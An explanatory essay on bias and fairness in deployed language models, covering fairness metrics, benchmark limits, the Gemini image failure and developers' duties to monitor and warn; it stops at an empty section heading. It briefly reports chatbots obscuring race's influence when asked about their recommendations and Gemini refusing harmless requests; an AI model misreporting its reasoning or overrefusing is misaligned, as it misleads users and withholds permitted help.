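# Developers' responsibility for fairness in deployed language models: monitoring outputs and telling users about known biases

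## What does it mean for a language model to be biased or unfair?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these systems for medical advice, cover letters and restaurant tips, and employers and hospitals use them in their own procedures. The company that trains a model can test it for unfair behaviour before release, but many unfair effects appear only once people use it. This raises the question of whether the company must keep monitoring the model's output after release and tell people about the biases it knows of. The answer depends on what "bias" and "unfairness" mean, and researchers agree on that less than one might expect.

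### Training and chance

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In later stages, called post-training, they give it examples of instructions carried out well and then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards answers that score highly on some criterion, often the preferences of human raters. Because people wrote the text used in the first stage, the model learns their prejudices from it. For that reason, the UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, calls bias in these models "fundamentally unavoidable". Post-training can reduce it considerably. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI compared four models before and after reinforcement learning and found biases roughly three to twelve times smaller afterwards, as rated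 by another language model.

A trained model computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the software normally draws one at random in proportion to them, so the same request sent twice can produce two different replies. This makes bias hard to see. Eloundou and colleagues discuss a request for project ideas in "ECE", an abbreviation that the model sometimes took to mean a field of education and sometimes a field of engineering. Suppose that half the answers concern education and half engineering, whatever the user's name. If we pick one answer to a woman and one to a man at random, there is a one-in-four chance that she gets education and he gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype even though the name has no effect, and the same chance of the reverse.

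If women instead get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the stereotyped pairing turns up in 36% of draws and the reverse in 16%. That 20-point gap is a real bias, but a woman who receives a list of education projects can't tell whether her name affected it. This kind of bias is visible only across many answers, and each user sees only a few. It can also depend on small changes in wording. In the actual ECE case, the answers varied with the name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the number 5 in the request with the word "some".

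### Bias, fairness and harm

Researchers use the word "bias" loosely. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the papers used the word for quite different behaviours, often without explaining who those behaviours harm or how. Some definitions treat bias as inherently wrong. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) equates a fair model with an unbiased one.

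It seems better to keep bias and fairness separate. Bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs linked to a group or a viewpoint, whether or not it does harm. Fairness is the standard by which someone judges such a difference acceptable, and there are several standards. For example, a chatbot that mentions pregnancy when a woman asks about nausea, but not when a man does, treats the sexes differently, and hardly anyone would object. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) also point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a model can show no disparity on a test and still not be fair in any sense that philosophers or fairness researchers would recognise. Measuring bias still involves value judgements. Blodgett and colleagues call the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process", and someone has to choose which groups to compare and which differences to count.

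Harm comes in two broad kinds. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes jobs, credit, care or other goods unfairly, as when a biased model rejects a qualified job applicant. Representational harm arises when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out, as when every doctor in a run of generated stories is a man and every nurse is a woman. This is a harm even if nobody loses a job over it. Researchers often justify work on stereotypes by suggesting that they could eventually lead to such a loss, but Blodgett and colleagues object that being demeaned is bad in itself. They also found that 30 of the 146 papers they reviewed gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

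Tests of a model can't directly measure the loss that unfairness causes people, because that loss happens when the model is used in the world. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) therefore adds a more testable criterion, capability fairness, which holds when a model performs equally well for different groups or when any difference is justified. Gaps in performance may plausibly predict later harm, but this is still an assumption.

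Eloundou and colleagues distinguish first-person fairness, towards the person using the chatbot, from third-person fairness, towards someone whom others judge with its help. First-person fairness is at issue when you write your résumé with a chatbot, and third-person fairness when an employer uses a model to screen it. Most older research deals with screening, lending and sentencing, whereas people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. Some requests involve both kinds of fairness. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, the quality of the help affects Lakisha and the content of the letter affects Emily. The practical difference is that screening produces yes-or-no decisions, which can be counted, and help with a cover letter doesn't.

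Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, distinguish harms at the level of the model, the system and society. Speech recognition shows how harm at one level can lead to harm at the next. At the model level, the software makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. At the system level, a court uses that software for its transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record, and a judge relies on them. At the society level, the effects add up across institutions and years. If the same model is used in decisions on jobs, education and housing, a person may face the same faulty inference each time. Even a good laboratory test of the model mostly captures model-level harms.

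Different parties act at these levels. The developer trains the model and makes it available. The term in EU law is "provider", which Raman and colleagues extend to anyone who offers a general-purpose model to others, even if somebody else trained it. The deployer uses the model in a product or a decision process, as the payments company Klarna does with an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. The user types the request. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, and how to divide the duties is a separate dispute. The job applicant may be none of the three and may never learn that a model was involved.

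### Four standards and one shortlist

A screening task illustrates the rival standards of fairness. Suppose a firm uses a model to pick applicants for interview from two groups of 1,000 each. 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B are qualified. In both groups, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
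| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 700 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 70 |
| Total selected | 450 (45%) | 310 (31%) |
| Qualified share of those selected | 89% | 77% |

This model is fair by one standard, equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group, and that unqualified people also have the same chance as each other across groups. Here, qualified people have an 80% chance in every group and unqualified people have a 10% chance. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to qualified people.

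Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group, so a model that selects 45% of one group and 31% of the other fails. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm could pass by choosing carefully in group A and filling its quota from group B with unqualified people. They also object that a perfect model would fail, because it would select exactly the qualified people, who make up 50% of A and 30% of B. These objections are strong if we trust the label "qualified". Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that parity is still useful in hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

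Equal precision, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, requires that the same share of shortlisted candidates be qualified in each group. The model fails this test too, since 89% of the shortlisted candidates from group A are qualified, compared with 77% from group B. An interviewer who knew those figures would have a reason to trust a shortlisted candidate from group B a little less, even though the model had treated equally qualified people identically.

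The firm could equalise precision by cutting the unqualified selections in group B from 70 to 30. Precision there would rise to 240 out of 270, or 89%, the same as in group A. But an unqualified applicant would then have a 10% chance of being selected in group A and about a 4% chance in group B, which violates equalised odds. Equal opportunity still holds, which fits the general result in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) that equal opportunity and equal precision can hold together if false positive rates are allowed to differ. If the firm wanted parity instead, it could raise group B's selection rate to 45% while still selecting 80% of its qualified applicants. It would then have to select 210 unqualified people from that group instead of 70, and precision there would drop to 53%.

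Chouldechova proved that no cleverer adjustment will get round the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates. Write p for the share of a group that is truly positive (here, qualified), PPV for precision, FPR for the share of unqualified people whom the model selects, and FNR for the share of qualified people whom it misses. Then, for any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

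If the precision is 8/9 and the miss rate is 20%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 10% when p is 0.5 and 4.3% when p is 0.3. As long as p differs between the groups and the model makes mistakes, the groups must also differ in precision, miss rate or false positive rate.

Chouldechova's result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reporters found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with rates that far apart, an imperfect tool could not satisfy both sides. The formula doesn't determine which error matters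 more, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

All of this assumes that the labels are correct, but the figure of only 300 qualified people in group B depends on someone's judgement. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of arrest records, which reflect where the police patrol as well as who breaks the law. Similarly, if past managers underrated people from group B, a model with equal error rates for both groups may still reproduce their bias.

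Kusner and colleagues offer a fourth standard. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. This standard applies to individuals and is causal, since one has to imagine the changed group membership together with everything that would have followed from it. In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while members of a certain race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer who prices by colour will overcharge members of that race without ever looking at race. In a simple linear model, including race in the calculation corrects this by cancelling the misleading part of the colour signal.

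For the shortlist, the counterfactual question is whether a rejected applicant from group B would have been shortlisted if they had lived as a member of group A, with the schooling and contacts that life would have brought. The table doesn't contain the information needed to answer this. Chatbot researchers often use a much simpler version, the counterfactual name test, in which they send the same request under different names and compare the replies. Anthis and colleagues warn against treating these name swaps as the full standard, since a realistic counterfactual would change more than a feature visible in the text. They also doubt that a general-purpose model can be fair in every context.

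### Personalisation or stereotyping?

People disagree about whether some differences in a model's responses need fixing. Eloundou and colleagues found that racial stereotypes generally got lower harm ratings than gender stereotypes, except in restaurant recommendations, where the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. One defense is that the guess will be useful on average if people with such names like those restaurants more often than others do, and that good waiters and travel agents make guesses all the time. One objection is that a name is an unreliable guide to ethnicity, let alone to taste, so the model ends up stereotyping a person who wanted pizza.

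A natural way to distinguish stereotyping from personalisation is to ask whether the user wanted their identity to affect the answer. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested seven chatbots of that year with about 120,000 artificial requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations. When the request included "keep in mind, I am Black", the recommended neighbourhoods had more Black residents, which such a user may well have intended. But the recommendations also shifted, though by less, when the user only mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation they had volunteered for. When the chatbots were asked afterwards whether race had influenced the recommendations, their answers tended to obscure its influence.

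Even when users invited personalisation, the results could be crude. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users held 7.8% of the cities' Black population, compared with more than half for those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended. Requests with no hint of race drew roughly the same recommendations that White users got, so other users had to say more about themselves to get a list that fitted them.

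Another way to separate bias from personalization is to ask whether the right answer depends on who is asking. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, chose questions where it shouldn't: whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, what salary to ask for in a fully described job, and whether an employer is breaking the law by not paying overtime. For these questions, any gap between the answers given to Black and White users counts as bias. The test works well for salaries, but it doesn't settle whether differences in restaurant recommendations are biased, because those have no single correct answer.

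Whether a model is biased against Black users may have no single answer, even where everyone agrees on what fair treatment would be. Across 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2, the researchers signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little or no average gap, while dialect and outright statements often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals favoured Black users and others favoured White users. How the prompt signalled a group changed the answers more than which group it signalled. Shifts in the answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users under the same signal, but at only about 0.66 within one group under different signals.

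For the disputed cases, Raman and colleagues want deployers to disclose what a system stores about its users and how it adapts its answers to them. They argue that it is hard to tell personalisation from stereotyping without this disclosure.

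## Why can fairness not be settled before release?

Anthis and colleagues argue that no developer can settle the fairness of a general-purpose model by testing it against a chosen standard before release. They examined the standards that researchers devised for narrow systems, such as credit scoring, and concluded that each one either doesn't carry over to a chatbot or can't be met in practice. They think better measurement wouldn't change this, because the obstacles come from the breadth of the model's training data and uses. If a developer can't establish fairness before release, someone has to keep checking afterwards, which is the first half of the case for continuing duties.

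### Sensitive attributes in free text

The simplest way to stop a model from discriminating is to hide the sensitive attribute from it. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. A bank, for example, can delete the gender column from its data. Some married couples with Apple Cards noticed that the wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

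Free text has no column of sensitive attributes, such as nationality, that developers could delete. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar. Changing it to "a country" keeps the grammar but loses the implication that Alice probably went to Brazil and spoke the language. Other clues are harder to spot. People of lower status in a group tend to say "I" more often, and Spanish and German nouns carry gender, so a gender-neutral Spanish corpus might need new words. Language models can also predict a writer's age, sex and location from Reddit posts.

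This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it rules out only one remedy. That remedy is not very good, since the car insurer in the earlier example was unaware of race and still overcharged people.

### Requirements that multiply and conflict

The hiring model described earlier would meet the standard of equal precision in a town where half of each group is qualified. The same model would fail in a town where only 30% of group B is qualified. Anthis and colleagues cite Lechner and colleagues (2021), who showed that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations to which someone might apply it. A court can check a risk score against the people in its own jurisdiction, but a chatbot has no local population to be checked against.

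What counts as fair depends on how a model is used as well as where. A lender should probably ignore a customer's sex, but a doctor often can't, and a user who wants help with an email about sexism at work needs the model to take gender into account. If the developer removes information about gender to protect the borrower, the patient may get worse advice. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some context would leave too little information for the model to be useful. Ideally, the developer would remove the link between gender and creditworthiness only while the model was assessing loans. Anthis and colleagues think that current methods, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), can't do this reliably.

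Raman and colleagues give an example in which removing a bias could remove a valuable use. Many old American property deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a home. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, but they remain in the records, and since 2021 California has required its counties to find and redact them. Santa Clara County alone has 24 million deed records. Surani, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Mistral 7B, to find the clauses (*AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, 2025). It searched 5.2 million pages in six days for $258, work they estimate would have taken one employee almost ten years. On test pages, the model found 99% of the covenants with no false positives. A keyword search had a false positive rate of 28.9%, partly because "white" is also a surname and a street name.

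For this job, the model has to recognise a clause against people "not of the Caucasian Race" and quote it so that the county's lawyers can check it. A model that had learned never to repeat racist language might refuse. But Raman and colleagues say only that this may happen, and Surani and colleagues didn't compare a debiased model with an ordinary one. A developer can also try to stop a model from producing racist abuse while leaving it able to recognise and quote racist language. About 3,000 labelled pages were enough to train the county's model, so a deployer may sometimes be able to restore a lost use by retraining, at least when the model is open enough to allow it.

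### Fair parts, unfair whole

Even if a developer produced a fair model, the system around it could still be unfair. In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Dwork and Ilvento show how this happens in online advertising. They use a standard called individual fairness, which allows two people's chances in a given task to differ only as much as the people differ in ways relevant to that task.

Suppose that Ann and Ben are equally suited to a job, and an employer bids half the time to show each of them its job advert. A grocery service bids for Ann 60% of the time and for Ben 20%, which is fair for its purpose because Ann buys far more groceries online. There is room for one advert, and the grocery service always outbids the employer. Ann sees the job advert only when the employer bids and the grocery service does not, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. Ben sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of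 the time. Ben is therefore twice as likely to see the job advert, even though both advertisers treated him and Ann fairly.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks on which people differ at all, there are fair bidders who produce this kind of unfairness, and that no rule for choosing between rival bids prevents it. Their remedy is for the website to pick one of the two advertisers by tossing a coin and only then ask whether it wants to bid. Ann and Ben then each see the job advert 25% of the time, but some advertising space is left empty, and only someone who controls the whole system can make the change. Testing the parts separately can't reliably show whether the system is fair, since parts that look unfair can also combine into a fair whole.

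This matters for language models because a developer's model is often one part of a larger product. A well-known example is Google's Gemini chatbot, which in February 2024 drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers and non-white medieval Vikings. Three weeks after launching the image feature, Google stopped it from generating people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The chatbot relied on a separate image model, Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

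Google didn't explain how the parts had interacted. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of its ethical AI team, suggested in the Anchorage Daily News story *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator after it created a female pope and Black founding father* (2024) that Google might have been adding ethnic terms to users' requests without showing them. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, saw something similar in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, where a language model expands the request before the image model draws it. "A group of rich people" became a "diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but the expansion of "rich people" didn't mention diversity. When they asked for "a successful person", the expanded request they gave as typical mentioned neither race nor sex, yet the image model drew 20 people who all appeared to be young white men. The image model had added the stereotype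 here, so testing only the expanded requests would have missed it.

The Gemini case shows that the same adjustment can improve pictures of football players and spoil pictures of history. It illustrates Dwork and Ilvento's theorem only loosely, because nobody had shown that each part was fair on its own. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a more practical explanation, blaming the failure mostly on "not thorough testing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI* (2024).

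### Why benchmarks predict use poorly

Suppose a developer wants to test a model for 100 uses in 20 countries, with users who differ by sex, three age bands, five races, five religions and whether they have a disability. That makes 300 kinds of user and 600,000 cases, and each case needs many answers because replies vary by chance. Developers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and hope that the results also hold in real use. Anthropic and Google have both tested models on BBQ, a benchmark whose questions few real users ask. It asks a model to judge people from very little information, such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths.

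In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Lum, Anthis and colleagues examined whether such "trick tests" predict bias in realistic tasks. In one test, they gave the model sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked whom "he" referred to. They then changed "he" to "she" and checked whether the model's confidence in the right answer fell. They also gave models fragments such as "accountant is" and measured how likely the next word was to be male or female. This gave them two more scores, one for how far the predictions were from an even split and one for whether they leaned male or female overall.

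In the realistic tests, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, short character sketches for product research, and exercises for people learning English. Each task covered 40 occupations, with at least 30 texts per occupation. The researchers counted the pronouns and calculated the same three scores.

The study covered seven models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size looked least biased on all three trick tests. Across the nine combinations of realistic task and score, it was least biased in only two, fewer than the average of three expected from picking one of the three models at random. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a developer who had tested bedtime stories would still know little about character sketches.

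The study includes only nine comparisons and covers only gender and occupation in models that are now old. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the wording of the requests themselves instead of sampling it from real users. But later studies have had similar results. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) turned BBQ's questions into story openings for models to continue, and the results were inconsistent with those of the multiple-choice version.

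In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models with about 45,000 prompts, covering the same groups in seven kinds of task. When GPT-5.4-mini agreed to decide who should get authority or resources, it always chose the stereotypical option, but it did so in only 57% of sentence completions, where 50% would mean no preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotype 16% of the time when judging which of two scenarios was more plausible. Kumar and colleagues, who work at the AI company Enkrypt AI, conclude that models resist stereotypes in obvious bias tests and reproduce them in subtler ones. GPT-5.4-mini's scores show the opposite pattern, so it seems safer to conclude only that how biased a model appears depends on the task.

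The most direct evidence comes from *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025), for which Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely trained three models that respond to speech to answer multiple-choice tests of gender bias in particular ways, for example by always choosing the anti-stereotypical answer. The models became nearly perfect on the test they had trained on, but only part of the behaviour carried over to another multiple-choice test. One model that had learned to be neutral mostly answered "None of the above" on the new test.

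Then the researchers asked for therapy advice, career advice, a promotion decision and a story, using male and female voices. The training produced modest and inconsistent changes, and some scores moved in unintended directions. A developer's usual post-training is much broader than learning to pick the right option, and might carry over better. The experiment still shows that someone can fix a benchmark score without fixing the behaviour people care about.

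General measures of quality may not help much either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning and so influence what it learns. Across 24 reward models, scores on a standard quality benchmark had a correlation of only −0.09 with the size of gender bias. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but developers can't assume that a reward model with a higher benchmark score is fairer.

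In *Bias Ahead*, Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) try to flag risky requests before the model answers. They collected 12,801 prompts, most of them from real users, and labelled 2,710 as sensitive because they touched on subjects such as religion, mental health or identity. They gave 500 prompts to three small open models, three times each, and rated all 4,500 answers by hand. The models did fairly well on religion and politics but worse on relationships and health. All three completed "Man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse".

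The researchers also trained a program to recognise sensitive prompts. It was right 91% of the time on their own data, but on a Korean dataset it caught only about half of the sensitive questions. A program trained on the Korean data labelled almost everything in the researchers' data as sensitive. So these programs, like the models they are meant to protect, are less reliable in new contexts.

Voria and colleagues drew all 500 prompts from the sensitive categories and didn't rate answers to ordinary prompts for comparison, so their ratings can't show that sensitive prompts cause more failures. Many of the failures, such as helping a user hide an affair, weren't biases. A filter like this would also probably miss requests that look harmless, like the one about "ECE".

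### How much does the argument prove?

Anthis and colleagues show something weaker than impossibility. They acknowledge that they didn't develop their claims mathematically and that a new standard, designed for general-purpose models, might avoid the obstacles. Unlike Chouldechova's theorem, much of their argument rests on judgements about what is feasible, which can become outdated. They suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in whatever way the context requires. The case for continuing duties still holds, because nobody currently knows how to certify a general-purpose model as fair before release.

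A more serious objection is that developers can greatly reduce bias even if perfect fairness may be infeasible. Post-training made the name biases that OpenAI measured several times smaller, without anyone first settling the theory of fairness. Within weeks of the Gemini failure, Brin said the system should be at least 80% better on the cases Google had covered. Anthis and colleagues leave open how far a model can partially satisfy the standards.

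This objection seems right, so developers should do a lot before release. But both improvements are on cases the developer thought to test, and the benchmark evidence gives little reason to expect the same improvement on other cases. Any bias that remains can also matter. Ferrara (2023) warned in *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* that small biases in a model may have very large effects. If a hiring tool screens five million applicants from one group, lowering their interview rate by one percentage point means 50,000 fewer of them get an interview.

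The claim that "fairness depends on context" could also become an excuse for weak testing. The developer can say that only the deployer knows the context, and the deployer can say that it didn't build the model. The Gemini case shows why this is a poor defence, since Google could have thought to test a request for a German soldier from 1943 before release. Raman and colleagues, who put great weight on context, still expect providers to deal with "clear and egregious" problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. They also want general correlations between a model's behaviour and group attributes reported, even where the consequences are uncertain.

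The failures of existing benchmarks are also a reason to build better ones. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a method for generating more realistic questions, with people checking the resulting benchmark. Anthis and colleagues favour tests for specific contexts and think AI could help produce them at scale. However, a model that writes or grades the tests may fail to detect biases it shares with the model it is testing.

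A model's uses are just as varied after release, but a developer monitoring them no longer has to consider every possible population and use. It can examine the actual ones, starting with the most common or most dangerous. Realistic testing before release also depends on information about actual use. Lum and colleagues had to guess how a parent would ask for a bedtime story because so little of this data was public, which is one reason Anthis and colleagues want developers to share it. A developer that keeps records of real requests can use them to write the tests for its next model.

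## Who is responsible: the developer, the deployer or the user?

Even if someone has to keep checking a model after release, that isn't necessarily the developer's job. If a recruitment agency ranks applicants with a chatbot, the agency chose to do that, and the manager who reads the ranking could ignore it. The case for giving the developer some of the duties is that it knows the model, has control over it, benefits from it and can help prevent harm.

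### Four grounds for a developer's duty

Much of the bias in a language model shows up only across many answers, and the developer can see more answers than anyone else. Suppose a screening model recommends 30% of applicants from one group and 29% of equally qualified applicants from another. An agency using the model would need about 33,000 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this gap from chance, by a standard sample-size calculation. Few agencies have that many applicants. The developer could find the gap by pooling requests from hundreds of agencies, if its contracts let it look at them.

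*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided among developers, deployers and users. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt a model to the setting where harm happens, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users know best what they want the model for, but may never hear of the faults the developer found. The developer's knowledge is therefore a reason to tell others about those faults, but not to take over their decisions.

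A duty to disclose only known biases would reward developers for not looking, because a developer that ran no tests would know of no biases to disclose. Developers should therefore also have a duty to look for biases, which after release means monitoring the model's outputs.

If responsibility depends on control, developers bear more of it than they did when software came on disks. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the model on computers it owns or rents, and can retrain or withdraw it at any time. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, observe that providers reserve this power in their contracts while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when customers use the service. They want whoever actually controls each part of a system to be accountable for it. The deployer controls other parts. In a hiring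 system, for example, it decides whether to remove names from résumés and whether a person reviews the rejections. An ordinary user controls little beyond the wording of the request, and even less of the process with AI agents, because the user sets a goal and the system chooses the steps.

Developers also benefit when people use their models, because they often charge by the amount of use and some improve their models with data from their customers' products. It seems unfair for a company to keep that income while rejected applicants bear the losses. Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, mentions in its review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper that the difficulty of finding one culprit has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless.

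Benefit is probably the weakest of the four grounds. Deployers and users benefit too, and a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from a harmful use of it. Benefit is also a better guide to who should pay for harm than to who should test for it. Reed and colleagues give a similar list, but with contribution to the risk instead of benefit. Contribution seems the better ground, since a free model can do as much damage as a paid one.

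A developer's improvement to a model reaches every product built on it, whereas a deployer can improve only its own product. But this capacity can't create a duty by itself. A rival laboratory may be just as able to test the model, and nobody thinks it has to. Capacity matters once a company has helped to create the risk, and it also limits what the company can be expected to do. For example, a developer can retrain a model that gives women worse medical advice, but it can't see whether the nurses in a particular hospital overrule that advice.

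Under the four grounds, different parties are therefore responsible for different tasks. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI, such as a bank, mainly responsible, and add duties for developers and deployers who affect the risk.

### Dividing the work

Raman and colleagues propose a detailed division of responsibility. They ask developers to study how their choices affect bias later on, including which biases survive fine-tuning, what kind of fine-tuning reduces them and whether the safeguards withstand attacks. A developer that can't afford this research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it.

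Raman and colleagues also want developers to disclose which companies use their models and in which fields. If a screening product discriminates, the fault may lie in the model, in the deployer's changes to it or in how a client used it. Without a record of who supplied whom, the developer and the deployer can each blame the other.

Deployers are closer to the people affected. They would test the system in its real setting and disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system personalises its answers, and what people use it for. Some of this information would go only to auditors or government agencies. Recording that someone is queer or a non-citizen can put them at risk, so Raman and colleagues want companies to collect as little of this data as possible and keep it separate.

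On this scheme, developers have "more indirect than direct responsibilities" for fairness, partly because fairness depends on how people use a model, and partly because researchers don't yet know how far a model's biases carry over into versions that others fine-tune. For similar reasons, Raman and colleagues don't currently ask developers to disclose their training data, which companies often treat as a trade secret and which nobody yet knows how to interpret reliably. They hope developers can eventually take on more responsibility as understanding improves.

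Raman and colleagues say they don't intend this to excuse developers, though it could sound that way. Their claim covers only developers that are not also deployers, so OpenAI would have both sets of duties for ChatGPT.

Even for pure developers, "indirect" seems too weak in one common case. Many deployers don't fine-tune the model but only send it the customer's request and pass on the reply, so the uncertainty about fine-tuning hardly matters. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, a facial recognition service that works badly for some groups makes every application that relies on it work badly for them too. OpenAI, as the developer, also did the post-training that made its models' name biases several times smaller, and most deployers could not have done it.

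Anthis and colleagues ask developers that deploy language models to share information about how people use the models and how the models respond to real requests, so that outside researchers can run realistic tests. This would reveal more than a customer list, which might show that a bank uses a certain model but not what answers the bank's customers received.

Publishing chatbot conversations can violate people's privacy. Raman and colleagues point out that published collections have included people's sexual preferences and drug habits. Letting approved researchers study such conversations under supervision would be safer than publishing them. A customer list would still help, because researchers could use it to work out which conversations to ask for.

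### What product law suggests about warnings

American product law addresses a similar problem for ordinary goods, namely what a manufacturer owes people when it learns of a danger after the sale. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes this law in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which isn't binding but is followed by many courts. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm to persons or property if it gave no warning after the sale when a reasonable person in its position would have. This can apply even if the product was not defective when sold, which suits a model whose faults appear only in use.

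Manufacturers dread this duty, since they could owe warnings for decades on everything they ever sold. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) reports that the legal scholars Henderson and Twerski called it a "monster duty". Section 10 limits it with four conditions:

- The seller knows of a substantial danger from the product, or "reasonably should know" of it.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
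- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a federal court in New Hampshire considered these conditions after a man fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was seriously injured. The manufacturer, Textron, had sold the car to a dealer, who leased it to the track. The only warning was on the dashboard, where someone riding on the back wouldn't see it. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of a man who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back. The court allowed the claim against Textron to go to trial, even though the car had passed through two other businesses before the accident. It didn't decide whether Textron was liable.

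A developer that reports a bias only in a system card, the technical document published with a model, may be making the same mistake as Textron, because the people at risk are unlikely to see the report.

Suppose a chatbot tends to suggest lower salaries to users with women's names, and the developer has measured the gap. The developer then clearly knows about it. Without the test, the words "reasonably should know" might still apply, although they don't specify how hard a company has to look. It is less clear that the gap creates a substantial risk of "harm to persons or property". That phrase describes a broken leg more naturally than a low salary, and a demeaning stereotype less naturally than either. A lawsuit over biased text might well fail for this reason. The moral argument is less affected, because being underpaid for years is a serious harm whether or not product law covers it.

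Users are easier to find and warn than golf-car passengers, since many have accounts, and they are unlikely to know about the gap because each sees only their own answers. A developer can also identify the companies that pay for access to its model, as Textron could identify its dealer, who used to ask it for replacement stickers. But the developer usually can't identify the applicants those companies screen.

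A user who receives the warning could leave their name out when asking about pay, though people may not do this in practice. A company that deploys the model has more options, such as removing names automatically, running its own comparison or buying a different model. The case for a detailed warning is therefore stronger for deployers than for users, and a warned deployer can also protect applicants whom the developer can't reach.

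Telling account holders about a bias takes very little effort, and most of the work is finding it. The risk from a bias varies more than the effort of finding and reporting it. A slightly stereotyped list of restaurants hardly justifies a warning, but a small bias in recruitment can deny thousands of people an interview. If a developer warned about every difference it measured, users would probably miss the serious ones.

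The analogy supports a limited duty to warn about substantial biases, first to the companies that can correct for them. This duty is too weak in one respect, because a developer that runs its own model can often reduce the bias, in which case a warning is only a stopgap. For Textron, a warning was the practical remedy because it could not alter the cars it had already sold without getting them back.

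### Does responsibility dissolve along the supply chain?

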